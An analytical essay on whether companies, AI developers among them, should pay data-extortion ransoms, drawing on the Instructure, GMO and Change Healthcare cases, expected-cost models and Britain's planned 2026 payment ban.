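林's *「お名前.com」不正アクセス、補償申請約30億円に GMOインターネットが決算説明会で謝罪* (2026) reports that on 13 November GMO said it expected the breach to cost 3.05 billion yen (about $19 million) directly, and that customers had claimed about 3 billion yen in compensation. These figures may overlap, and the total is not final. The direct cost is well under half of a $50 million ransom but about 19 times a $1 million one. Much of it pays for harm the attackers did before the refusal. The only known harm that clearly resulted from the refusal is the publication of one customer's details.

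GMO promised to cover customers' losses and to pay each customer a further 5,000 yen (about $30), as Kageyama (2026) reported in *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation*. Kumagai admitted that his own staff had warned of the weakness and that the company had not acted properly on the warning. He took a 30% pay cut for three months. A company in that position has a particular duty to compensate its customers, since they suffer from its mistake as well as from its refusal to pay. Coinbase also promised to reimburse customers who were tricked. Both companies chose to spend their money on the people the criminals had harmed, which is probably the fairest way to refuse. But reimbursement can make up for a trading loss far better than for the exposure of someone's private life.

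### Is refusal only easy when the files are harmless?

Sceptics can say that companies refuse to pay when they have little to lose. Grafana fits this description, because the hackers had code that was probably mostly public and, by the company's account, no customer data. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if thieves had its customers' secrets.

GMO, however, refused to pay even though the attackers had its customers' trading logins and were threatening to publish their personal details. So some companies do refuse when other people stand to suffer. Whether refusing was better for GMO's customers depends on what a payment could still have prevented. It could not have reversed trades that had already happened, but it might have stopped further leaks if the attackers had kept their promise.

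GMO could also make much of the stolen data useless without the attackers' cooperation. It told customers to change their passwords from another device. Because some trading programs stay logged in after a password change, it also asked trading companies to end all open sessions and to block orders coming from its own service. Once they did so, any promise not to use the stolen logins was worth much less.

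How hard it is for an AI developer to refuse depends on what the thieves took. Mistral's case is like Grafana's, if the stolen code mattered as little as Mistral says. Stolen access keys are like the passwords of GMO's customers, because the developer can cancel them. Mercor had a harder choice, because nobody can cancel its contractors' biometric data. The same is true of private chatbot conversations. The week before Grafana refused, Instructure, whose software schools use to run their courses, had reached an agreement with the hackers who stole students' personal information.

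## The argument for paying when refusal does more harm

Instructure's choice is easiest to defend from the point of view of the people whose data was stolen. Students don't choose the software that holds their messages, and patients don't choose a hospital's record system. They have no say in the company's security or its negotiations with thieves, yet they bear much of the harm if it refuses to pay on principle.

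A manager also has a narrower job than a government. Police and legislators try to reduce crime in general. A company that holds people's records has promised to look after those people, and paying one ransom will hardly change what extortion earns worldwide. On this view, the manager should do whatever leaves the customers best off and let the authorities deal with the gangs.

Paying makes sense only if publication would seriously hurt people and the money makes publication less likely. An AI developer is most likely to face that choice over private chatbot conversations or, like Mercor, over biometric records. Grafana was right to refuse if the thieves had little more than public code.

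### Instructure, May 2026

Thousands of schools and universities use Instructure's platform, Canvas, for assignments, grades and messages. The company noticed an intruder on 29 April 2026, disclosed a breach on 1 May and said it had dealt with the threat. On 7 May, during final exams, a group called ShinyHunters got back in through a similar flaw and posted a ransom note on the login pages of about 300 customers. The group demanded roughly $10 million, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Instructure took Canvas offline and had it running again by the next day.

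ShinyHunters claimed to have 3.65 terabytes of data on about 275 million people at almost 9,000 schools, according to TechTarget's *Instructure cyberattack reignites ransom payment debate*. Instructure said the thieves had taken usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages. It found no evidence that they had passwords, dates of birth, government identifiers or financial information, according to Federal Student Aid (2026), an office of the US Department of Education. Most of the stolen data is not very sensitive, but the messages may include students telling their teachers about illness or trouble at home. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought the expectation of privacy set the breach apart from an ordinary leak of names and email addresses.

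The group also demanded ransoms from individual schools and threatened to publish data on 12 May. Some schools had already contacted the group to try to keep their data private, according to Insurance Journal's *Canvas’ Parent Company Reaches Agreement With Hacking Group Behind Breach* (2026).

On 11 May Instructure announced an "agreement". The company's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) says the thieves returned the data, supplied "shred logs" (records from a program that overwrites files), and told the company they would not extort any of its customers over the incident. Instructure declined to say whether it had paid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Educational system Canvas says it reached a deal with hackers* (2026). It almost certainly did. A ransomware negotiator told Reuters it was "fair to conclude that some money was sent", according to Security Boulevard's *PTFM?*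 (2026). Nobody has published the amount.

Canvas was already working again, so Instructure was paying only to keep the stolen data from being released. It said it paid to give customers "additional peace of mind" and conceded that there is "never complete certainty" with criminals, according to The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation*. A better reason for paying is that the deal covered every school at once. If Instructure had refused, ShinyHunters might have collected many smaller ransoms from schools with no experience of negotiating. Nobody knows how many would have paid, but some had approached the group, which makes the worry realistic.

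Security professionals mostly doubted that the money had bought much. Cynthia Kaiser, the former FBI official, told Deseret News (2026) that payment "does not end the threat" and that criminals use stolen data for as long as it is profitable. The researcher Allison Nixon pointed out that criminals can easily fake shred logs, as the security blog BushidoToken (2026) reported in *UK Cybercrime Journal*. Four days after the deal, the FBI warned publicly in *ShinyHunters* (2026) that the group could sell data from education platforms or use it to impersonate school staff.

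ShinyHunters did keep the visible part of its promise. Cyber Daily found that the group had removed every mention of Instructure and the schools from its leak site. When the University of Pennsylvania refused to pay ShinyHunters $1 million, the group published the university's data, according to Krebs on Security (2026). This is only one case, but it suggests the threat to publish the Canvas files was real.

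Looking back in September, the Institute for Security and Technology mentioned no leak of the Canvas files. In June, Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which measures the cost of major attacks, found that the breach had affected about 160 British universities and colleges but cost less than £10 million, the threshold at which it classifies an event. According to Computer Weekly's *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*, the centre thought criminals might still use the data for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The low losses don't prove that the payment worked, because losses would also be low if the data was not very useful to criminals.

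The agreement did not protect schools from ShinyHunters' other attacks. On 11 June Google's security researchers disclosed that the group was extorting organisations through a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software, and BushidoToken reported a breach at the University of Nottingham. The group had attacked education companies before Instructure paid, so the ransom may not have caused these attacks. But if the group received money in May, it had more to spend on the next campaign.

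The deal didn't repair Instructure's relations with its customers either. Many schools stayed disconnected because they didn't trust the company to control its own systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Former students and others had filed class actions by 20 June, though none had settled, according to *Canvas Data Breach Class Action (Instructure)* (2026). Schools were back on Canvas by August, and experts told Mangrum (2026), in *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack*, that local school systems probably couldn't build their own platforms. Schools therefore had little choice about who would hold their students' data, even after the breach.

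### What boards and negotiators say

Executives usually treat payment as a question of business risk. TechTarget lists the common reasons for paying: the organisation can't survive without the data, the disruption and reputational damage would cost more than the ransom, or lives are at stake, as in a hospital. It also cites a survey in which 58% of heads of corporate security said they would consider paying.

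Several of these reasons apply mainly when attackers have locked the victim's systems. The computer security team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote that paying is "not an easy call" and depends largely on whether the victim can restore its systems. If attackers have only stolen data, the remaining reasons to pay are the harm to the people in the files and the company's own losses from publication.

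Directors also have to consider lawsuits. Employees and shareholders increasingly present ransomware incidents as governance failures and may challenge the board's decisions during the crisis, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Cyber Governance* (2026). The board may have to explain why it let the data out if it refused, or why it trusted criminals if it paid.

Negotiators argue that the opening demand is a poor guide to what a victim will end up paying. A negotiator at Arete, an incident-response company, said that hackers in its cases lowered their demands by 70% on average. Arete sells negotiation services, so it has an interest in making this claim, and the figure appears to be several years old. A victim that can restore its own files and needs only a promise of deletion has extra leverage, because it can refuse to pay without losing the use of its data.

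Organisations with clear convictions about ransoms can change them rapidly once an attack happens, according to Cyber Daily's *To pay, or not to pay* (2026), an opinion piece prompted by the Instructure case. *Hard Choices in a Ransomware Attack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, remarks that few policymakers have experienced the shock of an attack. People who defend paying conclude that outsiders underestimate the stakes. But people under pressure also overvalue whatever promises to end it, which is why some companies decide in advance whether to pay.

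### The sum for a single attack

Take an invented company whose customer records thieves have copied. Publication would cost $100 million, counting the harm to customers as well as the company's own losses. The chance of publication is 90% if the company refuses and 60% if it pays. The thieves want $10 million. The expected costs are:

refuse: 0.9 × $100 million = $90 million

pay: (0.6 × $100 million) + $10 million = $70 million

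Payment removes $30 million of expected loss for $10 million, so the company comes out $20 million ahead. More generally, paying is cheaper when

ransom < (chance of publication after refusal − chance after payment) × cost of publication

The answer depends on four numbers. Changing one at a time and leaving the others alone gives these limits:

| Assumption | In the example | Refusing is cheaper if it is |
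|---|---|---|
| Cost of publication | $100 million | below about $33 million |
| Chance of publication after refusal | 90% | below 70% |
| Chance of publication after payment | 60% | above 80% |
| Total paid to the thieves | $10 million | above $30 million |

The 60% figure is the hardest of these to defend because it depends on how often thieves keep their promises. The total paid is also uncertain because the thieves may demand another payment.

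The calculation also rests on unstated assumptions. It treats publication as the only danger, but thieves who take the money may keep the files off their leak site and sell them to fraudsters. It assumes that paying doesn't attract further attacks. If payment raised the company's chance of another $80 million crisis by 25 percentage points, the $20 million advantage would disappear. It also leaves out harm to others. If the thieves use the ransom to do more than $20 million of harm to other victims, paying does more harm than good overall. Finally, it covers only one attack, and a company known to reason this way every time would give thieves a motive to attack it.

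Suppose Instructure paid the full $10 million to protect 275 million people, and that this cut the chance of publication by 30 percentage points. By the same formula, the payment was worth it if publication would have cost the average person more than about 12 cents. If the payment cut the chance by only 3 points, the threshold would be about $1.20. Giving the money to users instead would not have helped them much, since each would have received less than four cents. By contrast, the $20 million that criminals demanded from Coinbase came to more than $250 for each affected customer.

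This is probably the best numerical argument for Instructure's decision, but it should make people uneasy because it would justify paying almost any ransom if the thief had stolen enough records. The gangs that harm the most people would then earn the most.

### What insurance changes

Cyber insurance typically covers investigators, lawyers, the cost of notifying customers, lost income and claims by people whose data leaked. Many policies also reimburse a ransom and the negotiator's fee, usually only if the insurer agrees first and the recipient isn't under sanctions. The company normally pays the first part of any loss, and the policy may set a separate limit for each kind of cost.

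These limits can lead an insurer and its client to disagree about whether to pay. Suppose the invented company's policy covers the whole ransom and up to $20 million of the losses from publication. The insurer expects to pay $18 million (90% of $20 million) if the company refuses and $22 million (the $10 million ransom plus 60% of $20 million) if the company pays, so it would rather the company refused. The company would rather pay, because the insurer covers the ransom and paying reduces the company's expected uninsured losses from $72 million to $48 million. If the policy covered up to $50 million of publication losses, the insurer would expect to save $5 million when the company paid, so both would want to pay.

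Critics say that insurance finances extortion, but Meurs and colleagues found no sign that insured victims pay more often. Insurers also have a reason for restraint that a single victim lacks, because the next victim may be another of their clients. Arete describes underwriters as nervous about ransomware. But insurers can recover their costs by raising premiums, which limits this restraint.

### Present customers and future victims

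A moral disagreement about whom a company owes more underlies these calculations. Those who would pay say that the company collected these people's data, promised to protect it and failed, so it owes them whatever it can still do. It has no such relationship with future victims. Opponents reply that the company also has a duty not to harm strangers, and that financing criminals harms them.

The thieves, not the company, are responsible for the next attack, as defenders of payment sometimes point out, but they are equally responsible for publishing the files. If their guilt excuses the company for attacks that a ransom funds, it also excuses the company for the harm that follows a refusal.

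Opponents also suspect that managers favour present victims only because they can picture them. The economist Thomas Schelling described this tendency in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He wrote that strangers will send money for one little girl's operation, but few care when the loss of a tax makes hospitals slightly more dangerous for everyone. A chief executive who hears from frightened parents all week, but never from pupils at the next school to be threatened, may be making the same mistake.

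Some philosophers think favoring identifiable victims is not simply a mistake. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging a risky choice by how it looks to each affected person in advance, instead of adding up everyone's harms. By that standard, a student who will very probably have private messages exposed has a stronger complaint than a stranger whose risk of a future attack rises very slightly. But many tiny risks can add up to near-certain harm for somebody. If the ransom pays for a successful attack on another school, its pupils will suffer just as much, although nobody could have named them beforehand.

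The two groups may also overlap. ShinyHunters was attacking universities again a month after the Canvas deal, and a student whose messages Instructure protected in May could be among the victims of a later campaign. So even a company that cares only about its own customers has to consider what its payment will fund.

The duty to present customers therefore seems strongest when publication would do them severe and permanent harm and the ransom is small. It seems much weaker when the harm is mild and the ransom could support a gang for a year. Anyone who cares about both present customers and future victims should consider the size of the payment as well as the suffering it might prevent.

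### Protecting users or protecting the company

It is convenient for a company to say it paid to protect its users, because keeping stolen files off the internet also keeps them from journalists, competitors and lawyers, who might discover how much data the company collected. Instructure had its own reasons to want the crisis over. Schools were cutting their connections, and a congressional committee had asked for a briefing hours before the company announced the agreement.

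Mixed motives don't make a payment wrong, since it can protect users whatever the board had in mind. But a company's interests can differ from its users'. Suppose that in the invented example the company would bear $20 million of the $100 million cost and its customers the rest. A selfish board would refuse to pay $10 million because payment would save the company only $6 million, even though it would save everyone together $30 million. Self-interest can also lead a company to pay when its users would want it to refuse, if the files would embarrass the executives but hardly affect anyone else. The hope of a smaller fine is a poor selfish reason to pay, at least in Britain, where paying attackers does not count as a precaution, as Sophos explained.

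A company's conduct after paying is better evidence of its motives than its announcement. If it cared about its users, it would tell them that the thieves might still have their data and help them guard against fraud. The Cyber Monitoring Centre advises that companies that pay should carefully explain the remaining risks to the people affected. PowerSchool, another supplier of school software, told schools about an earlier breach only after it had settled with the attacker, so the schools had no chance to object or prepare.

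Instructure did better than that, though its record is mixed. It disclosed the breach early and admitted that it couldn't be certain of the thieves' promise. But its chief executive, Steve Daly, had told customers they didn't need to do anything, less than a week before the FBI warned that criminals might use the data to impersonate teachers and financial aid offices. Because Instructure hasn't said whether it paid, or how much, schools can't judge whether the deal was good for their students.

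## The argument for banning payments by law

Managers may have good reasons to pay a ransom, such as protecting current customers, but every payment adds to the criminals' income. Each victim may therefore gain by paying while victims as a whole lose. Supporters of a payment ban, a law that forbids some or all victims to pay a ransom, doubt that companies can solve this problem by deciding case by case, so they want a rule that binds everyone.

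### How each victim can gain while all of them lose

For the invented company whose customer records thieves have copied, an attack costs $90 million on average if it refuses to pay and $70 million if it pays. Suppose 1,000 companies face the same costs and criminals attack 100 of them each year, an attack rate of 10%. Suppose also that the rate would fall to 5% if nobody paid, and that each refusal causes a hundredth of that fall.

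A victim that refuses then loses $20 million. Its refusal lowers the attack rate by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth about $35,000 to each company (0.05% × $70 million) and $35 million to all of them together. The refusal does more good than harm, but almost all of the good goes to other companies. So every victim pays, and each company's expected yearly loss is higher than if all of them had refused:

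everybody pays: 10% × $70 million = $7 million

nobody pays: 5% × $90 million = $4.5 million

AI developers face what economists call a collective action problem. They could promise each other not to pay extortionists, but each would still gain by breaking the promise once thieves had its files. A law that penalizes paying can make refusal the cheaper choice for each victim.

The argument depends on how much a ban would reduce attacks. With these costs, a ban leaves companies better off only if it cuts the attack rate by more than about 22%, from 10% to below 7.8%. If it cut the rate by a tenth, to 9%, each company would expect to lose $8.1 million a year, more than it would if every company paid.

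The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used similar reasoning when it consulted on a ban in 2025. According to its *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), a ban should make the organisations it covers unattractive targets and leave gangs less profit to reinvest. Of 231 respondents, 72% supported a ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure, as did 82% of respondents from those sectors. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but some potential victims evidently want the law to take away their choice to pay.

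A ban would also help a company that already wants to refuse. Directors can be sued whether they pay or not. If payment were illegal, shareholders could still blame them for the security breach but hardly for refusing to pay. The directors also wouldn't need to worry that a rival in the same position would quietly pay and keep its customers.

### Objections to a ban

Some victims would pay despite a ban and hide it. In 2016, with no ban in place, Uber gave $100,000 to hackers who had copied data on 57 million people, and passed the money off as a reward for reporting a security flaw. The public found out a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Some of the Home Office's respondents also feared that international companies would pay through entities outside Britain.

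Supporters of a ban can argue that a large ransom is hard to pay in secret. A company needs lawyers, negotiators and someone to buy the cryptocurrency, and most of them would not risk prosecution for a client. The thieves could also demand more money by threatening to report the illegal payment. This argument is weaker for a small firm whose owner can buy bitcoin alone. It also doesn't solve a problem for the police, because a victim that has paid illegally is unlikely to call them.

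A ban could also ruin small firms, because a firm without usable backups may have to choose between paying and closing. Ellie Ludlam, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, asked how organisations would recover if they had no technical means of restoring their systems. A government can help such firms or exempt them, but the Home Office's respondents warned that if the rules had a size threshold, criminals would move on to those the rules didn't cover, and firms might arrange their business to stay below the threshold.

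This objection mostly concerns encryption, so a ban limited to suppression payments would spare most of the firms that might otherwise close. But gangs would then have a reason to go back to encrypting, because they could still collect money for the key.

Respondents also worried that fining victims would punish them a second time. The Home Office could meet part of this concern by using civil rather than criminal penalties, or by scaling penalties to the organisation's size. But a small fine would not stop payments. In the example, paying saves the company $20 million. If the authorities caught half of those who paid, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make refusing cheaper on average.

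People whose records were stolen have a stronger complaint against a ban than the company does, because their records could be exposed by a ban that mainly protects future victims. The state would have good reason to compensate them for that loss, though money would address only part of their complaint.

The hardest objection to a ban is that criminals might attack several hospitals soon after it took effect, to find out whether ministers would let patients suffer. If the government allowed a payment, gangs would learn that they could get an exception by causing enough suffering. If it didn't, patients could die. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which analyses blood tests for London hospitals, delayed a test result and contributed to a patient's death.

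Supporters reply that paying a ransom doesn't reopen a hospital at once, since staff still have to decrypt and check every system, and the key may not work. They are right, but a slow recovery may still be better than none. In the British consultation, 43% of respondents supported an exemptions process for a ban and 40% opposed one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). An exemption for extreme emergencies is probably unavoidable, because people would not believe a government that promised never to allow one. A narrower exemption would give criminals less to gain from creating such an emergency.

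### The British plan of 3 December 2026

Britain plans to ban ransom payments by the public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by providers of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The plan extends an existing rule that government departments may not pay. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) describes the ban as the "first of its kind", although North Carolina and Florida already forbid their public bodies to pay.

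The Cabinet Office defines ransomware as malicious software that encrypts or steals data. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban would apply even when criminals only steal data, and that organisations that broke it would face fines. If so, a British hospital could not pay criminals to keep stolen patient records private.

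Other private companies could still pay, but they would have to tell the government within 24 hours of paying, according to Business Quarter's *Britain advances restrictions on ransomware payments* (2026). The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that medium-sized and large organisations must also report a ransomware incident within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days.

The plan takes its definitions of size from the Companies Act 2006. Under limits that took effect in April 2025, a company generally counts as small if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million and no more than 50 employees. Small companies can report voluntarily, and the Cabinet Office says more than 300 businesses did so in the past year. The government has also set aside £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses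 get expert advice and respond to attacks.

The plan is weaker than the one the government published in July 2025, which would have required victims outside the ban to tell officials before paying. The Home Office called this a payment prevention regime. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that an earlier, stricter idea would have required a licence for any extortion payment.

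| | July 2025 proposals | Plan of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ban | Public bodies and regulated critical infrastructure | Public bodies and critical infrastructure |
| Other victims that want to pay | Tell the government first; it could block the payment | Tell the government within 24 hours after paying |
| Reports of attacks | After 72 hours and 28 days, for all victims or those above a threshold | After 72 hours and 28 days, for medium-sized and large organisations |

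Under the new plan, officials will hear of a payment only after it is made. The 2025 proposal would have let them first check whether the recipient was under sanctions and perhaps suggest another course. Victims who complied would have received proof to show to any broker handling the payment, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A report of the incident made within 72 hours may still reach officials before a ransom is paid, but they will have no new power to stop the payment.

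Neither the Cabinet Office's announcement nor Jarvis's statement mentioned the dropped requirement. The consultation may partly explain the decision. Only 47% of respondents supported applying the regime to the whole economy, and more opposed than supported the versions limited by size. Several asked how quickly the government would decide, which matters because thieves set deadlines of a few days.

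Jarvis has defended the ban as a way to protect critical services, and the Cabinet Office's announcement doesn't explain why other private firms may still pay. In 2025 the Home Office called its package "targeted and proportionate", which suggests that it considered a general ban too heavy a burden, likely in part because a ban could ruin firms. But if the ban is meant to solve the collective problem, exempting most companies leaves most of the criminals' income in place.

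A partial ban can hurt the organisations it covers. Suppose it binds 50 of the 1,000 invented companies and criminals can't tell which. Five fewer victims pay each year, and the attack rate falls from 10% to 9.75%. A covered company's expected loss rises from $7 million to about $8.8 million, while everyone else's falls to about $6.8 million. If the ban covered only hospitals and power companies, they would lose more money while shops and software firms benefited. The covered organisations would gain only if criminals recognised them and stayed away.

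Criminals can easily recognise a hospital or a council, but private infrastructure is harder to identify. According to a BBC report that Martin cites, the government will privately tell operators that it classes them as critical, but for security reasons it won't publish a full list. A spokesperson did not respond when The Record, the news site where Martin works, asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay. A victim could tell the criminals that the ban covers it, but a company outside the ban could make the same claim to get rid of them.

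At a Royal United Services Institute workshop in early 2025, some of the 38 participants doubted that a ban would prevent many attacks, because most criminals take whatever opportunity they find. Zorz reports that they also put British victims at only a single-digit percentage of the world total, so gangs would hardly notice the lost income. The collective problem therefore also arises between countries, because Britain would bear all the drawbacks of its ban but share the benefit with everyone else.

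None of these measures is in force. The government intends to put them into its National Security Bill and to publish more detail in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December. It has not decided the size of the fines or a start date. Jarvis said in December 2025 that there would be "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*, but the new announcement doesn't mention them. The government has not said whether the ban would extend to suppliers of the organisations it covers. The law firm Goodwin's summary of the 2025 proposals, *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy*, lists their effect outside Britain as another open question.

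### Reporting duties, sanctions and a joint pledge

Australia considered a ban but chose mandatory reporting instead. CyberCX's *Ban on paying hacker ransoms is inevitable, but not yet* (2023) reports that industry opposition persuaded the government in 2023 to leave a ban out of its cyber security strategy, though the government might introduce one in two years. The Cyber Security Act of 2024 lets victims pay but requires them to tell the government within 72 hours of paying. Since 30 May 2025, this duty has covered businesses with a turnover above A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure.

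According to the law firm Maddocks, Australia's reporting duty also applies when a victim gives an extortionist some "other benefit" instead of money, and the maximum fine for not reporting is A$18,780. That is far less than most ransoms, but reporting is a small burden, so a small penalty may be enough. A parliamentary committee will review the law after 1 December 2027, according to the law firm Mallesons.

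Supporters of a rival British bill say Australia's scheme has been successful, according to Westminster Brief. Their bill would require companies with a turnover above £25 million, and any company responsible for critical infrastructure, to report an attack within 72 hours. A reporting scheme can collect information successfully without reducing the number of ransoms. It addresses the collective problem only indirectly, by helping the police find the criminals.

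Sanctions already work as a partial ban on payments in the United States and Britain. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, warned in 2021 that it could fine a victim for sending money to someone under sanctions, even if the victim didn't know who the recipient was. It gave the same warning to insurers and negotiators who help with payments. A victim may apply for a licence to pay, but OFAC said it would normally refuse. It also said it would treat a prompt report to the police as a strong reason for leniency. The rules apply equally to encryption and data extortion, because they depend on who gets the money.

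Criminals respond to sanctions by hiding who they are. Members of Evil Corp, a Russian group that the United States sanctioned in 2019, later used other gangs' ransomware, apparently so that victims would not realise whom they were paying. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but its authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of the cyber sanctions only in 2026, according to Martin. Paying a sanctioned gang is therefore illegal in Britain, but the risk of punishment has probably been small so far.

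In a 2023 joint statement, members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative also agreed that institutions under their national governments' authority should not pay ransoms. The pledge answers the complaint that governments ask companies to make sacrifices that governments would avoid. It doesn't bind private companies, and it has no penalties, so a government that broke it would lose only its reputation for keeping its word.

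Proposals for a general ban have made less progress. A task force convened by the Institute for Security and Technology argued in 2024 that governments should improve victims' defences and the help available to them before banning payments. Supporters of an immediate ban can answer that organisations will put off those improvements while they can still pay attackers. Some also point to Italy, which froze the assets of kidnap victims' families to stop them paying ransoms.

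A licence is a compromise, since it makes refusal the default and lets officials decide which emergencies justify paying. It would also make those officials responsible for the consequences. Families would blame them if they refused and the thieves published children's medical records, and if they approved, they would be officially consenting to fund a gang. That may be part of why Britain's licence idea was not adopted, though the government has not said so.

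### Whether AI developers would be covered

Britain doesn't class AI development as one of its 13 sectors of critical national infrastructure. A private developer in London could therefore still pay a ransom under the December plan, unless the government treated it as critical for some other reason. A medium-sized or large developer would have to report an attack and any ransom. A startup with 30 employees and little revenue would normally have no such duty, even if it held a valuable model.

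It's unclear whether every theft of weights would count as a ransomware incident under the reporting duty. An intruder who copies files with a stolen password may use no malicious software, so a literal reading of the Cabinet Office's definition would exclude the theft. If the reporting duty has the same scope as the ban the BBC described, the duty would cover such a theft.

The company that runs the developer's computers is more likely to fall under the ban. The July 2025 proposals aimed the payment ban at infrastructure that has a regulator, and a separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would make data centres a regulated essential service, according to the UK government. It would cover shared data centres above one megawatt of capacity and those serving a single company above ten megawatts, according to Mondaq. Sites that train large models use far more than that.

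But two bills would have to become law first. Parliament was still considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in late November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG expects the bill's data-centre rules to start only after further regulations. CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* says the government has not yet established which cloud platforms and data-centre operators the ban would cover.

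Banning hosting providers from paying would do little for a developer whose files were stolen from its provider. In the second Fireworks breach, criminals got in through an outside cloud provider. If that happened in Britain under the ban, the provider could not legally pay, but the thieves could send their demand to the developer, which still could pay.

A developer that runs its own large data centre in Britain might fall under the ban. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate companies established outside Britain, including American ones, as operators of essential services. The government has not said whether the ban would then apply to the whole company or only to attacks on the data centre. If it applied to the whole company, an American developer might be barred from paying thieves who had copied files from its offices in California.

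A developer could also come under regulation as a supplier. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) describes new rules for suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These might include an AI company whose models a hospital or power grid relied on, though the government would still have to decide whether the payment ban covered suppliers.

Whether a state-funded laboratory may pay a ransom depends on who runs it. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it is already banned from paying. The Cabinet Office names schools among the public bodies under the ban but doesn't mention universities, which Britain's statistics office classes as outside the public sector. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer for AI research, and it is unclear whether the university could pay a ransom over stolen data. A private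 company wouldn't become a public body merely by accepting a research grant.

Outside Britain, a private developer is mostly free to pay. American developers have to obey sanctions rules, which would make paying an unidentified group such as TeamPCP legally risky. A developer that does business in Australia and exceeds the turnover threshold would have to report a ransom payment there. It might also have to report withdrawing a product on an extortionist's demand, if that counted as a benefit to the extortionist. The Counter Ransomware Initiative's pledge would apply only to a laboratory under a national government's authority.

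## Whether paying keeps stolen data private

Most private AI developers are free to pay, so a developer whose data is stolen has to judge how much paying would help. Paying made sense for the invented company above because it was assumed to cut the chance of publication from 90% to 60%. The evidence is patchy, but it suggests a smaller drop.

### A key and a promise

A victim who buys a decryption key soon learns whether it works. Of the 119 paying victims whom Meurs and colleagues studied, three never got a key and eight got one that came late or worked only in part, but all eleven could tell that something was wrong.

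A company that pays for deletion cannot verify it, since a thief can delete one copy while the victim watches and keep another. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that Ray Umerley, the security chief of Coveware, which Veeam owns, tells clients to be "very careful with the word 'delete'".

The affiliate, the group that runs the leak site and whoever stored the files could each have a copy, and paying keeps the data private only if none of them leaks it. If all three have copies and each has an independent 90% chance of not leaking the data, the chance that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

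An extortionist's promise to keep stolen data private has no end date. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone leaks the files, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 40%. An AI developer's plans for an unreleased product may be worthless to a competitor in a year, so a year of silence could be worth buying, but fingerprints and private conversations stay sensitive for much longer.

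### Payments that failed

Change Healthcare handles prescriptions and insurance claims for American hospitals and pharmacies. In February 2024 the ransomware group BlackCat disrupted its services for weeks. On 1 March a cryptocurrency address that researchers had linked to BlackCat received about $22 million, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Two days later an affiliate called Notchy complained on a Russian-language criminal forum that BlackCat had kept the whole ransom and he still had four terabytes of the stolen data. BlackCat's affiliates normally earned 60% to 90% of a ransom, so by his account the group owed him at least $13 million.

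BlackCat then shut down, posting what looked like a fake police seizure notice. In April a new group, RansomHub, listed Change Healthcare on its leak site and claimed to have four terabytes of its data. The company saw no sign of a second break-in. *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* (2024) reports that *WIRED* found RansomHub's samples credible, but that it was unclear whether Notchy had brought the files to the group or the group had got them some other way. RansomHub leaked some of the data and tried to extort the company again, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*. The ransom was meant to buy a decryption key as well as keep the data private, so it may not have been a complete waste.

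PowerSchool, which supplies school software, paid an undisclosed sum after a data theft in December 2024 and settled with its attacker before telling schools about the breach. It told customers that it had observed the data's deletion and expected no further spread, according to *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025). WPR reported that one Wisconsin school district passed this assurance on to families and told them they didn't need to do anything.

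In May 2025, staff in more than 20 North Carolina school districts received emails demanding Bitcoin to keep student data private, according to Whiteboard Advisors. PowerSchool then said it had known the criminals might not delete the data but had felt a duty to pay. The state's education department replied that the company's assurance had "proven to be incorrect", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The payment therefore also did some harm, because families who believed the assurance had less reason to guard against fraud for several months.

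A similar case in June 2026 involved Klue, a market-intelligence company that held its customers' sales notes and price quotes. A group called Icarus stole this data, and on 24 June Klue said Icarus was taking steps to delete it. But a second group had obtained the data, reportedly through a mistake by the Icarus operator, and was demanding money from Klue's customers. It claimed 195 companies were affected, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*. Icarus asked Klue to tell its customers not to pay the other group, Cyber Daily reported.

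The second group also claimed that Klue had paid Icarus, but nobody has confirmed this. If Klue did pay, it paid only one of the two groups that had the files. Mercor's reported payment carried the same risk, because both TeamPCP and LAPSUS$ may have had its data.

### What the police found on LockBit's servers

In February 2024 British police, working with the FBI and others, took over the servers of LockBit, a criminal group that had collected more than $120 million in ransoms. Some of the data on the servers belonged to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. DAC Beachcroft's *LockBit Locked down* adds that LockBit kept such data on its own servers or on file-sharing sites.

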